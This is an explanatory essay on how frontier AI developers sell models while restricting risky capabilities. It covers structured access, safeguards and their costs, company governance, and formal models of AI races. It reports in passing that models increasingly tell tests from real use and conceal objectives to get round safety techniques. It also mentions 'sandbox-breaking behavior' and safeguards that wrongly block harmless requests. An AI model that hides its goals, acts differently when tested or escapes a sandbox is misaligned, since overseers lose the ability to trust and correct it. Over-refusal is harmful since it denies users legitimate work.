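# Releasing AI models quickly while restricting their risky capabilities: commercial incentives and safety costs

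## What does it mean to sell a model and hold part of it back?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train these models and sell access to them. The models have become good at breaking into computer systems and at laboratory biology, and some of these companies no longer sell every customer a model's full capabilities. Most customers get a version that handles nearly all requests but blocks or diverts certain ones about hacking or biology. A smaller group of customers, vetted by the company, can use more of the model's capabilities. Anthropic sells the same underlying model under different restrictions as Claude Fable, for the public, and Claude Mythos, for approved organisations.

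### How a model reaches its customers

A trained model is a file containing a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) distinguishes the model from the system, which is the model plus the interface, data connections and safety filters that a developer adds. The same model can be used in many systems with very different risks. Selling a model while holding part of it back mostly means changing the system without changing the weights.

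Customers can use a model in several ways. The most familiar is an app such as ChatGPT, where a person types messages and reads the replies. Businesses more often use a programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests, and they pay by the amount of text. Big cloud companies also resell models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the technical documentation for the June 2026 launch, lists Fable 5 on Anthropic's own interface and on the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026), offered it in two forms, one that keeps the customer's data inside Amazon's infrastructure and one that Anthropic operates and Amazon bills for. Customers who buy through a reseller must still meet the developer's conditions. AWS (2026) told buyers of the next version that Anthropic's rules on data storage, safety review and access apply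 wherever the model is offered.

The fourth way is to download the weights. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's models have all reached users this way. Anyone with enough hardware can then run the model, retrain it or pass it on.

In the first three cases access is "hosted", meaning that the weights stay on servers run by the developer or its reseller. Only hosted access can reliably be narrowed or withdrawn later. Shevlane (2022) explains in *Structured Access* that this is because a model is both information and a tool. Sharing the information permanently gives away the tool too, but a developer who hosts the model can let people use the tool without sharing the information. The developer can then require users to log in, monitor their queries, limit how often they make them, ban those who break the rules, and remove an ability that turns out to be dangerous. Developers of downloadable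 software have some weaker substitutes, such as licence keys that expire or weights designed so that performance collapses if someone retrains them. Shevlane calls this route an uphill struggle because the software runs on somebody else's computer.

A developer can withdraw a model only while it controls the weights. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two models it had launched three days earlier. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the London defence think tank RUSI, Anthropic suspended access for every customer to avoid the difficulty of complying person by person. It later restored access. In 2022, Stability AI planned to host its image generator Stable Diffusion for a while before publishing the weights. But according to Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), someone leaked the weights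 12 days into the hosted release, and Stability AI had no way to recall them.

Hosting also offers incomplete protection. Thieves can steal weights from a server, and a competitor can ask a hosted model many questions and train a new model on the answers, a practice called distillation. Switching a model off also doesn't remove attack code that someone has already obtained from it.

### One skill, two uses

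All this matters more because the dangerous abilities are mostly not separate from the useful ones. A dual-use capability serves both protective and harmful ends, and software security is the standard example. Programs contain mistakes, and some of these, called vulnerabilities, let an outsider read or change things that the programmer meant to protect. If a user asks a model to find the vulnerabilities in some code, the code's owner could use the resulting list to repair it, but an attacker could use the same list to break in. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) uses almost this request, "find vulnerabilities in my code", to show why intent is so hard to judge, and concedes that restrictions meant to prevent harm have hindered honest work.

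The two users act differently only after the model has found the flaw. A filter that checks only the request can't identify who owns the code, so the developer must either find out who is asking or accept some mix of blocking honest people and helping dishonest ones.

Leaving out a piece of the software doesn't solve the problem either. Shevlane gives the example of DialoGPT, a chatbot whose developers at Microsoft worried about its offensive replies and so published it without the final piece of code, which turns the model's output into text. Users who found a substitute online could use the full model, while the rest couldn't use it at all. Shevlane argues that with this kind of "how to" knowledge, there is no point at which a person knows enough to do only the good things.

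Refusing everyone access also has a drawback. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a study of access to AI for cyber defence, argues that attackers may get similar abilities from open models slightly behind the best ones, from theft, or from their own development work, while defenders who respect the rules go without. The strength of this argument depends on the attackers' alternatives. If criminals can download something nearly as good, withholding the hosted model mainly hurts the people repairing software. If attackers can't get anything comparable, withholding the model gives defenders more time to repair software before it can be attacked that way.

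### Between everything and nothing

Solaiman's paper describes release as a gradient with six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, available through a cloud or programming interface, downloadable, and fully open, which includes the training data and all other components. In this scheme, general availability is hosted release to any paying or registered customer without individual vetting. Companies that want a more limited release have four main options, which they often combine.

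In a staged release, the developer first releases a weaker version of the model, or gives access to a small group, and uses the time before full release to look for misuse and let other people prepare. The delay helps only if somebody does that work, and a leak ends it early.

Under restricted access, only approved people can use a model or some of its abilities. *Asymmetry by Design* divides this into "manage access", where a fairly large number of vetted defenders get medium-risk abilities under identity checks and monitoring, and "deny by default", where a select few get the most dangerous ones. Managing access is complicated to administer and may limit adoption, while denying by default gives up much of the defensive benefit because most defenders don't get access. Vetting works much better when the developer hosts the model. Solaiman points out that approved users can share passwords,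 share screens or pass on the weights themselves, but a developer that hosts the model can at least revoke the account.

Under the third option, the customer receives only finished outputs and never interacts with the model directly. In August 2026, Anthropic began running its code-scanning product on Mythos 5. A customer picks a body of code, and the product returns a list of flaws, each with a severity rating and a suggested repair. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can steer the model directly, and that a person who receives only a patch or an alert has little to steer. DeepMind took a similar approach earlier, when it gave biologists AlphaFold 2's predictions of COVID-19 protein structures before it had built any interface to the model. Anthropic's argument is plausible,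 but it depends largely on customers scanning only code they own, which is how Anthropic describes the product. An attacker could use a list of flaws in somebody else's program without ever steering the model.

The last option is internal use, in which only the company's own staff work with the model. This is still deployment, although it looks like the most cautious option. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal deployment than about how they decide on public releases, and cites researchers who suspect that companies may largely lack internal rules for such decisions.

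Developers of open-weight models have fewer options for holding capabilities back. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) lists hosted access, early release to selected users, weights with safeguards trained into them, and no release of weights. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer restrict access to them.

### GPT-2 and "structured access"

In 2019, when AI models were far weaker, companies were already holding them back. That February OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could write coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own account, says the company delayed the release because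 it feared the model would be used for fake news, impersonation by email, and automated abuse on social media.

During the nine months, OpenAI signed agreements with four research institutions, which studied, among other things, whether GPT-2's text deceived people, how extremists might use the model, and whether software could detect its output. OpenAI staff also watched forums where disinformation groups gather. They saw some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly from people with little technical understanding, which had declined by mid-May. They reported minimal evidence of actual misuse but warned that they could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing.

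It is hard to tell from this whether the delay helped. It may have prevented harm, or GPT-2 may have been too weak to be worth abusing; Solaiman and colleagues noted that getting consistently convincing text out of it still took a lot of human supervision. Meanwhile, students at two universities had rebuilt the model independently, and one group published its version. By November, OpenAI's team accepted that secrecy would not work for GPT-2 because motivated people could reproduce it.

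In 2020, OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, private and let approved users reach the model through an interface. It sorted applications into those it considered generally safe, those it banned, such as spam, and those it would judge case by case. Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, used this as the early example of what the 2022 paper calls structured access, a controlled interaction meant to stop people from using a system harmfully or getting round the limits by modifying or copying it. Shevlane classes GPT-2's release as "selective disclosure" instead, because the smaller model OpenAI published first was worse at everything, including useful tasks, and anyone who downloaded it could retrain it as they liked.

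The paper also records that OpenAI's choice for GPT-3 was partly commercial. A company that offers a model through an interface can charge for requests as well as refuse them. Shevlane considers the objection that structured access lets a company with something to sell decide who may do what. Shevlane replies that open release lets each user do as they please but gives the public no say over common rules, and that governments or independent bodies could set the terms of access instead. That mostly hasn't happened. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) still starts from Solaiman's gradient and Shevlane's structured access, and criticizes both for leaving the decision to the developer. RUSI likewise treats the restricted releases of 2026 as consolidating a practice that began with GPT-2 and still lacks shared standards.

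### Five kinds of safety cost

A safety cost is anything a company gives up for safety. Five kinds come up again and again.

The first is testing before release, which takes staff, computing power and outside specialists. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic ran a bounty scheme in which outsiders searched for more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats all the safeguards. Testing has also become less conclusive. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written for a group of more than 30 countries and international organisations, found that models increasingly distinguish a test from real use, so tests can miss a dangerous ability.

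The second is running safeguards, which continues for as long as the model is on sale. The main safeguard is usually a safety classifier, a separate AI system that checks requests or answers and flags the dangerous ones. The classifier needs its own computing power. For its most capable models, Anthropic also stores all traffic for 30 days and logs every time an employee looks at it.

Third, safeguards produce false positives, meaning they wrongly block harmless requests. Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. But the company was temporarily diverting most requests about biology and chemistry to an older model, so a biochemist would trigger the safeguards far more often than an accountant, who might never notice them. Fable 5.2 has since reduced the burden, blocking 55% fewer requests in early tests, according to Pogorelec's *Claude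 Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic describes the newer model's safeguards as equally strong.

Lost sales are the fourth kind and the hardest to count, because a customer who never signs leaves no record. A company declines to serve some customers, and others reject its conditions. Fable 5 was not available with zero data retention, a contract term that bars the AI company from storing a customer's requests or the model's answers, so firms that required it could not buy the model. Three months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) presented changes to price, data retention and safeguards as a response to customer feedback.

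The fifth is delay. OpenAI took nine months to release GPT-2 in full, though it was not selling the model at the time. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its first Mythos model to a limited group of defenders through Project Glasswing. Most potential customers could not pay for it until June, when Anthropic put a version on general sale.

A company can accept one of these drawbacks to avoid another. Anthropic did so openly with Fable 5, saying it wanted to release the model safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". It accepted more false positives to reduce the delay, and its customers had more requests wrongly blocked as a result.

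### Revenue, feedback and spread

An early and wide release brings in money while the model is still ahead of its rivals. It also shows the developer what testing missed, such as harmless requests that the safeguards catch and new tricks that get past them. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic expected fewer requests to be wrongly diverted as its testing continued after launch. But some of the users who supply the money and feedback want the model for break-ins or weapons, and a wider release gives more of them a chance to get past the safeguards before the developer has learned how to stop them. Waiting or admitting fewer people reduces that danger, but it also reduces the income and the learning.

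## Why would a company worried about AI sell it at all?

Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders didn't take safety seriously enough. They then started a company that sells the same kind of model. Anthropic explains this position in Claude's Constitution, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It calls it a "calculated bet" that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers at the front than to leave that place to others. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, finds versions of this statement all over Anthropic's website.

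The case for selling AI rests on five claims. Safety researchers need the most capable models to work on. Only customers and investors can pay for such models. A leading company can influence how its industry behaves and what the law requires. Someone else would build the models anyway. The company will put its mission first even when that means making less money. If the last claim is false, the other four show only how the company could succeed commercially, not that its success would serve its mission.

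### Does safety research need the newest models?

Anthropic argued in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), its first full statement of strategy, that the most serious problems might arise only in systems close to human ability, and that researchers would struggle to make progress without studying such systems. OpenAI had similarly committed in its 2018 charter to working at the leading edge of AI, because it believed policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

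Much safety research can be done without selling AI. A university group that wants to test a new way of reading a model's internal workings, for example, can start with an open-weight model.

Some failures don't show up in weaker models, though. Anthropic described one in its share prospectus of October 2026, known as an S-1 after the form that US companies file before first selling stock to the public. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, the company told investors that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned may decline as a result. Nobody can study concealment in a model too weak to conceal anything. Anthropic also disclosed that its models now do a growing part of its research, safety research included. A group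 without a frontier model therefore lacks a research tool as well as a research subject. (Anthropic warned that a misaligned model could undermine that same work.)

So the claim holds for part of the field, but it establishes only that safety researchers need access to frontier models, not that they need to own the company that trains them. A developer could let outside evaluators work inside its offices. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Anthropic will do this whether or not its rivals do. The case for owning the company is that an owner can't be shut out the way an invited outsider can.

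### Who else could pay?

OpenAI tried doing without investors when it launched as a non-profit in 2015. Its founders wrote that it would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and could concentrate on benefiting people. But by 2019 it expected to need billions of dollars for computing and staff, so it created a company that could take investment, capping the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in.

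The sums have since grown larger than any charity could supply. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic raised $141 billion before its initial public offering (IPO, the first sale of its shares to the public) and has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company estimated the IPO and a private sale alongside it would raise about $117 billion more after costs.

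Critics answer that most of this money goes to building bigger models and only a small share to safety research. When OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to one safety programme in 2023, nobody else had promised as much. A small share of a huge budget still buys more research than any university could afford. But the rest of the budget makes models more capable, which gives safety researchers more to do, so whether safety keeps up depends on the share as well as the amount.

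The money also comes from companies with interests of their own. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers it financing to help pay for it, and bought about $1 billion of its stock in November. Google, which competes with Anthropic, bought about $10 billion. Partners such as Google and Amazon mostly hold shares without votes, so they can't order a launch, but they may not need to. A company that has promised its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars has to keep selling, even if every stockholder cares only about safety.

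### Do customers want safety?

If safer models sold better, a company's commercial interests would conflict with its mission less often. Anthropic hopes for this, and a spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants "to make safety something on which AI companies compete". The idea is plausible because a bank, for example, has good reason to avoid a model that leaks its data or obeys instructions hidden in a stranger's email.

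There is little evidence from anyone other than the companies on whether safety attracts customers. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI in June 2026 and credited its early focus on business customers. That explains who Anthropic sold to, but not whether they bought because of safety or because Claude was good at writing code. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz blames on disappointing models, a strong rival from OpenAI and Fable's rules on storing customers' data. Those rules exist partly to catch misuse, so a safety measure seems to have put customers off.

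Investors have been tolerant so far. Axios had warned that Anthropic's legal duty to weigh other interests against theirs could lead some of them to value the stock lower. Nolan reports that the market valued the company at about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, before the price fell back. This shows that a safety mission needn't deter investors, but not that buyers will pay extra for one.

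Customers probably also care about only some kinds of safety. Reliability and data protection benefit the firm that pays for them, but a safeguard against biological weapons almost entirely benefits people who aren't customers. Customers mainly notice that safeguard when it occasionally blocks a request.

### Setting an example and shaping the law

Anthropic wants to start what it calls a "race to the top" in the industry, in which it adopts a safety practice and shows that a company can do so and still make money, putting pressure on rivals to follow. This depends on commercial success, because rivals feel no pressure to copy a failing company. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published safety commitments, appointed independent directors and set up committees that are supposed to be able to intervene. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, says it is less clear that these arrangements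 work.

Lawmakers have listened to Anthropic, and its requests to them have been mixed. In 2024 it opposed the first version of California's AI safety bill SB 1047. After the legislature amended the bill, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote to the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the governor vetoed it. The company later endorsed SB 53, which took effect this year and which Lansing calls far weaker. In 2026 a draft federal bill leaked from Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it stronger than an existing proposal in some ways and weaker in others, and doubted that it was better than passing nothing because it would have overridden so many state laws.

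A company large enough to influence a law also has a business that the law could hurt, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the company proposed a given amendment to improve the law or to protect its business. Some of the people Anthropic might hope to speak for have rejected it as their representative. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". I think this record supports only a weaker form of the claim that leading companies have influence, which is that policymakers listen to them and that they ask for a mixture of things.

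### Would others build it anyway?

Anthropic's early history offers some support for this claim, because holding back its first model did not keep chatbots off the market. According to *Core Views*, the company trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November. Anthropic began selling Claude the following March, and it said the gap between Claude and what the public could already use had narrowed by then.

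This defence is weaker for a company in the lead. Every strong product that Anthropic sells shows rivals what is possible, encourages investors to fund them, and gives them answers to train on through distillation. Axios had Anthropic in "pole position" by June 2026, and a company in that position is no longer just keeping up with technology that others are developing. As Mowshowitz reads the S-1, Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", which means having AI systems build better AI systems, and the company argues that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. On the day the shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on closing that loop. One was Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the company in September over safety. Adler told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic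 "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

Anthropic argues that stopping alone would make things worse. According to its safety framework, quoted in the critical essay *Who Elected Anthropic*, if one careful developer paused, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The essay objects that Anthropic's lobbying on regulation, the spread of its vocabulary in policy debates and the demands of its capital structure help shape the competition that the company cites as its reason to continue.

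Several rich companies are building frontier models, and they would probably continue if Anthropic closed tomorrow. But they might move more slowly, and a delay of even a few months would help people who repair software or study how models deceive. The argument that others would build these models anyway is therefore a reasonable case for staying close behind the leader, but a weaker one for taking the lead.

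### When money and mission conflict

A company's priorities can also change. Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees, and former staff told Nolan that it has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Each founder owns about 240 million shares, worth around $20 billion at the offer price of $83. They have pledged to give away 80% of their stock, which reduces their financial incentive but would still leave each with about $4 billion.

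Anthropic has turned down money on principle at least once. It refused a term that would have let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and the company has asked the full court to rehear the case. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. The refusal is real evidence that Anthropic will accept a financial loss, but it concerned only what one customer could do with a model. Postponing a launch that every customer wants would be a different and probably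 more expensive decision.

Outsiders can inspect a company's legal powers more easily than the good intentions of its people, who may leave. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, companies whose directors must weigh other interests alongside profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists three interests its directors must balance: the stockholders' money, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a stated public benefit, which for Anthropic is "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term good.

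In practice, this frees directors more than it obliges them. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the sale of Twitter as an example in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Elon Musk offered so much more than Twitter's advisers thought the company was worth that its directors would have breached their duty to stockholders by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong owner for a public forum. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered such doubts. Similarly, Anthropic's board can legally delay a profitable model.

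Very little forces Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, to balance profit with the public interest. In Delaware, where it is incorporated, only stockholders with a minimum holding can sue over how directors strike that balance, so a hospital attacked by hackers using a model could not bring that claim. The company must also report periodically on how it has served the people it affects. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that its reports so far describe effort rather than results. Public benefit status isn't necessarily permanent either. Musk's company xAI became a public benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023 and dropped the status after about a year.

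### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Because the law leaves so much to the directors, it matters who chooses them. At Anthropic, the founders share that power with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes it as a "purpose trust", which trustees run to achieve an aim rather than to enrich a beneficiary. The trust could at first elect one of five directors. It gained the right to elect more as time passed and the company raised money, and it can now elect four of seven.

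*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) uses the S-1 to describe the five classes of shares that carry the powers.

| Holder | Class | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seven founders, through a company they own together | F (one share) | 50.1% on general stockholder matters, including the three directors the Trust doesn't elect | None |
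| Long-Term Benefit Trust | T (one share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | None |
| Public investors | A | The remaining 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| Business partners, including Amazon and Google | N | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| Employees other than the founders | E | A few limited matters | None |

Outside investors therefore have almost no say. Founders also own Class A shares, and issuing more stock can't dilute the 50.1%. If most of the founders can't agree on how to cast those votes, they are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The founders lose the 50.1% once their joint company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which slows any takeover of the board.

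The Trust has less power than "elects a majority" suggests. If Dario Amodei wanted to launch a model that the trustees thought unsafe, they couldn't forbid it. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the S-1 denies them authority over daily management and strategy. They could give advice or try to replace directors, but employees may get a say in one of the Trust's four seats. *Anthropic上市在即* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by TechCrunch, explains that if the trustees fill this "designated" seat, or remove its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can reject their decision and put it to a vote of employees. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, sits on that committee. The Trust has a majority of only one, so the designated seat may decide a board vote. Mowshowitz concludes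 that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

The Trust also had not been using all its power. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that one of the four board seats it fills had been empty since a director resigned in May. The seat was still empty in late October, so the Trust had chosen only three of the six sitting directors, and under the charter in force before the IPO the chief executive could break a tie. The trustees are a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz sees this as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

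Investors could also get around the Trust, at least before the IPO. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected early on that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish it, under terms that Anthropic hadn't published. The Harvard law professor Jesse Fried considers this power the design's best feature. He argues in Gioino (2026), *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that trustees who know a large majority of investors can remove them will push for safety up to a point and then back off. The critics and Fried expect the same behavior from the trustees but disagree about whether backing off is a flaw.

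### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Fried's view comes partly from what happened to OpenAI. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) studies companies that raise money from investors and then let self-appointed guardians decide how much profit to give up. Fried and Reiter found one earlier example, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever accepted independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors refused to renew the licence of Ben & Jerry's Israeli partner. After boycotts and a fall in its share price, Unilever overrode them and gave the partner a permanent right to sell the ice cream there.

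OpenAI's board had even clearer authority in November 2023, when it dismissed chief executive Sam Altman. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within days. Most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him then lost their seats. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to safety, so the episode didn't directly test whether the board could stop a dangerous model. But it showed that a legal right to remove the chief executive gives a board little power if the staff will leave too. Anthropic's rules give its own staff a formal vote in some disputes of this kind.

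On paper, OpenAI has stronger checks on releasing models than Anthropic does. OpenAI restructured in October 2025, and its non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the business and can appoint and remove all of its directors. Anthropic's Trust elects only a majority. An agreement with California's attorney general also lets the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. Stokel-Walker found no equally explicit rule in Anthropic's prospectus about who makes the final decision on a release.

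Most of the people who would have to apply it also run the business. Nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board, and Fried thinks they are no more constrained than their predecessors were in 2023. Two exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and serves only on the Foundation's board, and the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026 with a non-voting seat at the company's meetings. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a group of staff assesses each model and recommends safeguards, and Altman or a delegate decides whether to release it. The launch then goes ahead unless the safety committee steps in to stop it.

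Google DeepMind has no outside body of this kind to tell managers when to wait before selling a model. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, is an ordinary corporation in which Google's two founders hold most of the votes. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure and that Google had ended the talks. Alphabet's enormous advertising business can pay for DeepMind's research before any model earns a dollar, which makes DeepMind the best counterexample to the idea that a laboratory must sell its models to pay for them. But Google sells Gemini anyway, and Axios reported in June that it planned to raise $80 billion from investors to expand its AI infrastructure.

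## How strong is the incentive to release before a rival?

A company with patient owners can hold back a finished model for another month of testing. Whether it does depends on how much it would lose by waiting, and most of that loss comes from competitors who release their models in the meantime.

### One company's decision

In an invented example, a company has finished a model and could spend one more month testing it. The extra testing would cut the chance of a serious accident by 1 percentage point. An accident would cost the company $20 billion and everyone else $200 billion. But a rival is about to launch a similar product, and waiting would lower the company's chance of winning a $50 billion market by 2 percentage points.

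On average, waiting a month to test the model saves the company 1% of $20 billion, or $0.2 billion, and costs it 2% of $50 billion, or $1 billion. So it releases the model. For society, the month of testing is worth 1% of $220 billion, or $2.2 billion. Society loses much less than $1 billion by waiting, because the rival gains most of what the company gives up. Society's loss is that some customers get a worse product, or get one later.

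In this example, the company releases early even if everyone involved is careful and understands the risk. It would wait if it expected to pay more than $100 billion of the damage, because waiting would then save it more than it cost. It would also wait if its rival had to, because it would not fall behind and would do the extra testing for its own protection.

The company might argue that losing the market to a more dangerous rival would itself harm the public, but this may not matter much even if it is true. Suppose an accident were 5 percentage points more likely if the rival won. Waiting makes a rival win 2 points more likely, so it adds 0.02 × 0.05 × $220 billion, or $0.22 billion, to the cost of the delay. The increase in accident risk would have to exceed about 50 points for this argument to outweigh the $2.2 billion.

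In a partial release, the company would launch on time with the dangerous abilities blocked. It might then keep most of the $1 billion and still avoid most of the extra risk, depending on how well the blocks worked.

### Harm that falls on other people

An externality is a cost that a decision imposes on outsiders. It is a form of market failure because the price doesn't make the decision-maker pay for it. In the example, ten-elevenths of the damage falls on outsiders.

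Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they rarely race to the bottom on safety. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) says the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure penalize them for their failures. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes these pressures as weak or missing in AI because most uses need little or no approval, liability law is underdeveloped, and customers struggle to judge how safe a model is. That description predates the US government's 2026 interventions, but liability has still barely been tested.

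Liability is also limited because a company can't pay more than it is worth. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates that people would each pay about $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death. For some 340 million Americans, that comes to $34 trillion, or about 19 times Anthropic's value at the end of its first day of trading. No court could collect that from one company, so the threat of a lawsuit deters ordinary accidents better than catastrophes.

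### A race with one winner

The invented example holds the rival's behaviour fixed, but the rival is making the same calculation. Researchers use formal models of AI races to study where this leads, usually by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own.

Much of the later work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* is the level of "enmity" between teams. When *e* = 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for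 a team as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than seeing a rival win. Against this, the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case a disaster is now ε likelier. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives

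*s* = μ/(*en*), or full safety if that comes to more than 1.

"Racing to the Precipice" models a race in which AI teams can skip safety precautions to finish sooner. In one version, no team knows its own capability or its rivals', and capability can affect the outcome as much as skipping precautions does (μ = 1). At maximum enmity, where each team considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If enmity falls to half that level, the chance with five teams drops to 60%, and in a two-team race both teams take full precautions.

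That sensitivity to enmity matters because the model assumes a single winner, which fits today's market badly. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell frontier models at the same time, and the company that launches second still earns a lot. The model would fit better if the first company to reach some future level of AI could shut the others out. It also assumes that any increase in safety reduces speed, although some safety work makes a product better.

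### Dividing a budget between speed and safety

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, make the relationship between safety and performance adjustable. Each company buys computing power at a price *r* and divides it between the two. Its chance of winning, *q*, is its share of the industry's total performance. In the basic version its expected payoff is

σ*q* − (1 − σ)*d* − *rX*,

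where σ is the chance that nobody causes a disaster, *d* is what a disaster costs the company, and *X* is all the computing power it buys. Two numbers, α and β, set how quickly extra computing power improves safety and performance. A third, θ, sets how much harder a model becomes to make safe as its performance rises.

When the companies are identical, more expensive computing power makes the outcome safer only if θ is greater than α/β. For example, if α and β are both 0.5, the threshold is 1. If a company then doubles its spending on both safety and performance, the odds that it avoids a disaster fall by 29% when θ is 2, because the added risk from better performance outweighs the added safety. The odds rise by 19% when θ is 0.5. A tax on chips would therefore make the outcome safer in the first case and less safe in the second.

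Jensen and his co-authors also tested subsidies, which bear on Anthropic's hope that a safety-focused company can do good by leading. A large enough subsidy to one company makes disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can focus on safety. A smaller subsidy can backfire, since the rivals cut corners to keep up. If one company fears a disaster more than the other does, it is often better to subsidise the *less* worried one, which then feels less pressure to take risks. The companies in the model value safety only because it protects their winnings, and Jensen and colleagues note that a company that cared purely about safety would behave differently. Their results come from solving many numerical cases rather than from a proof, and θ is an assumption.

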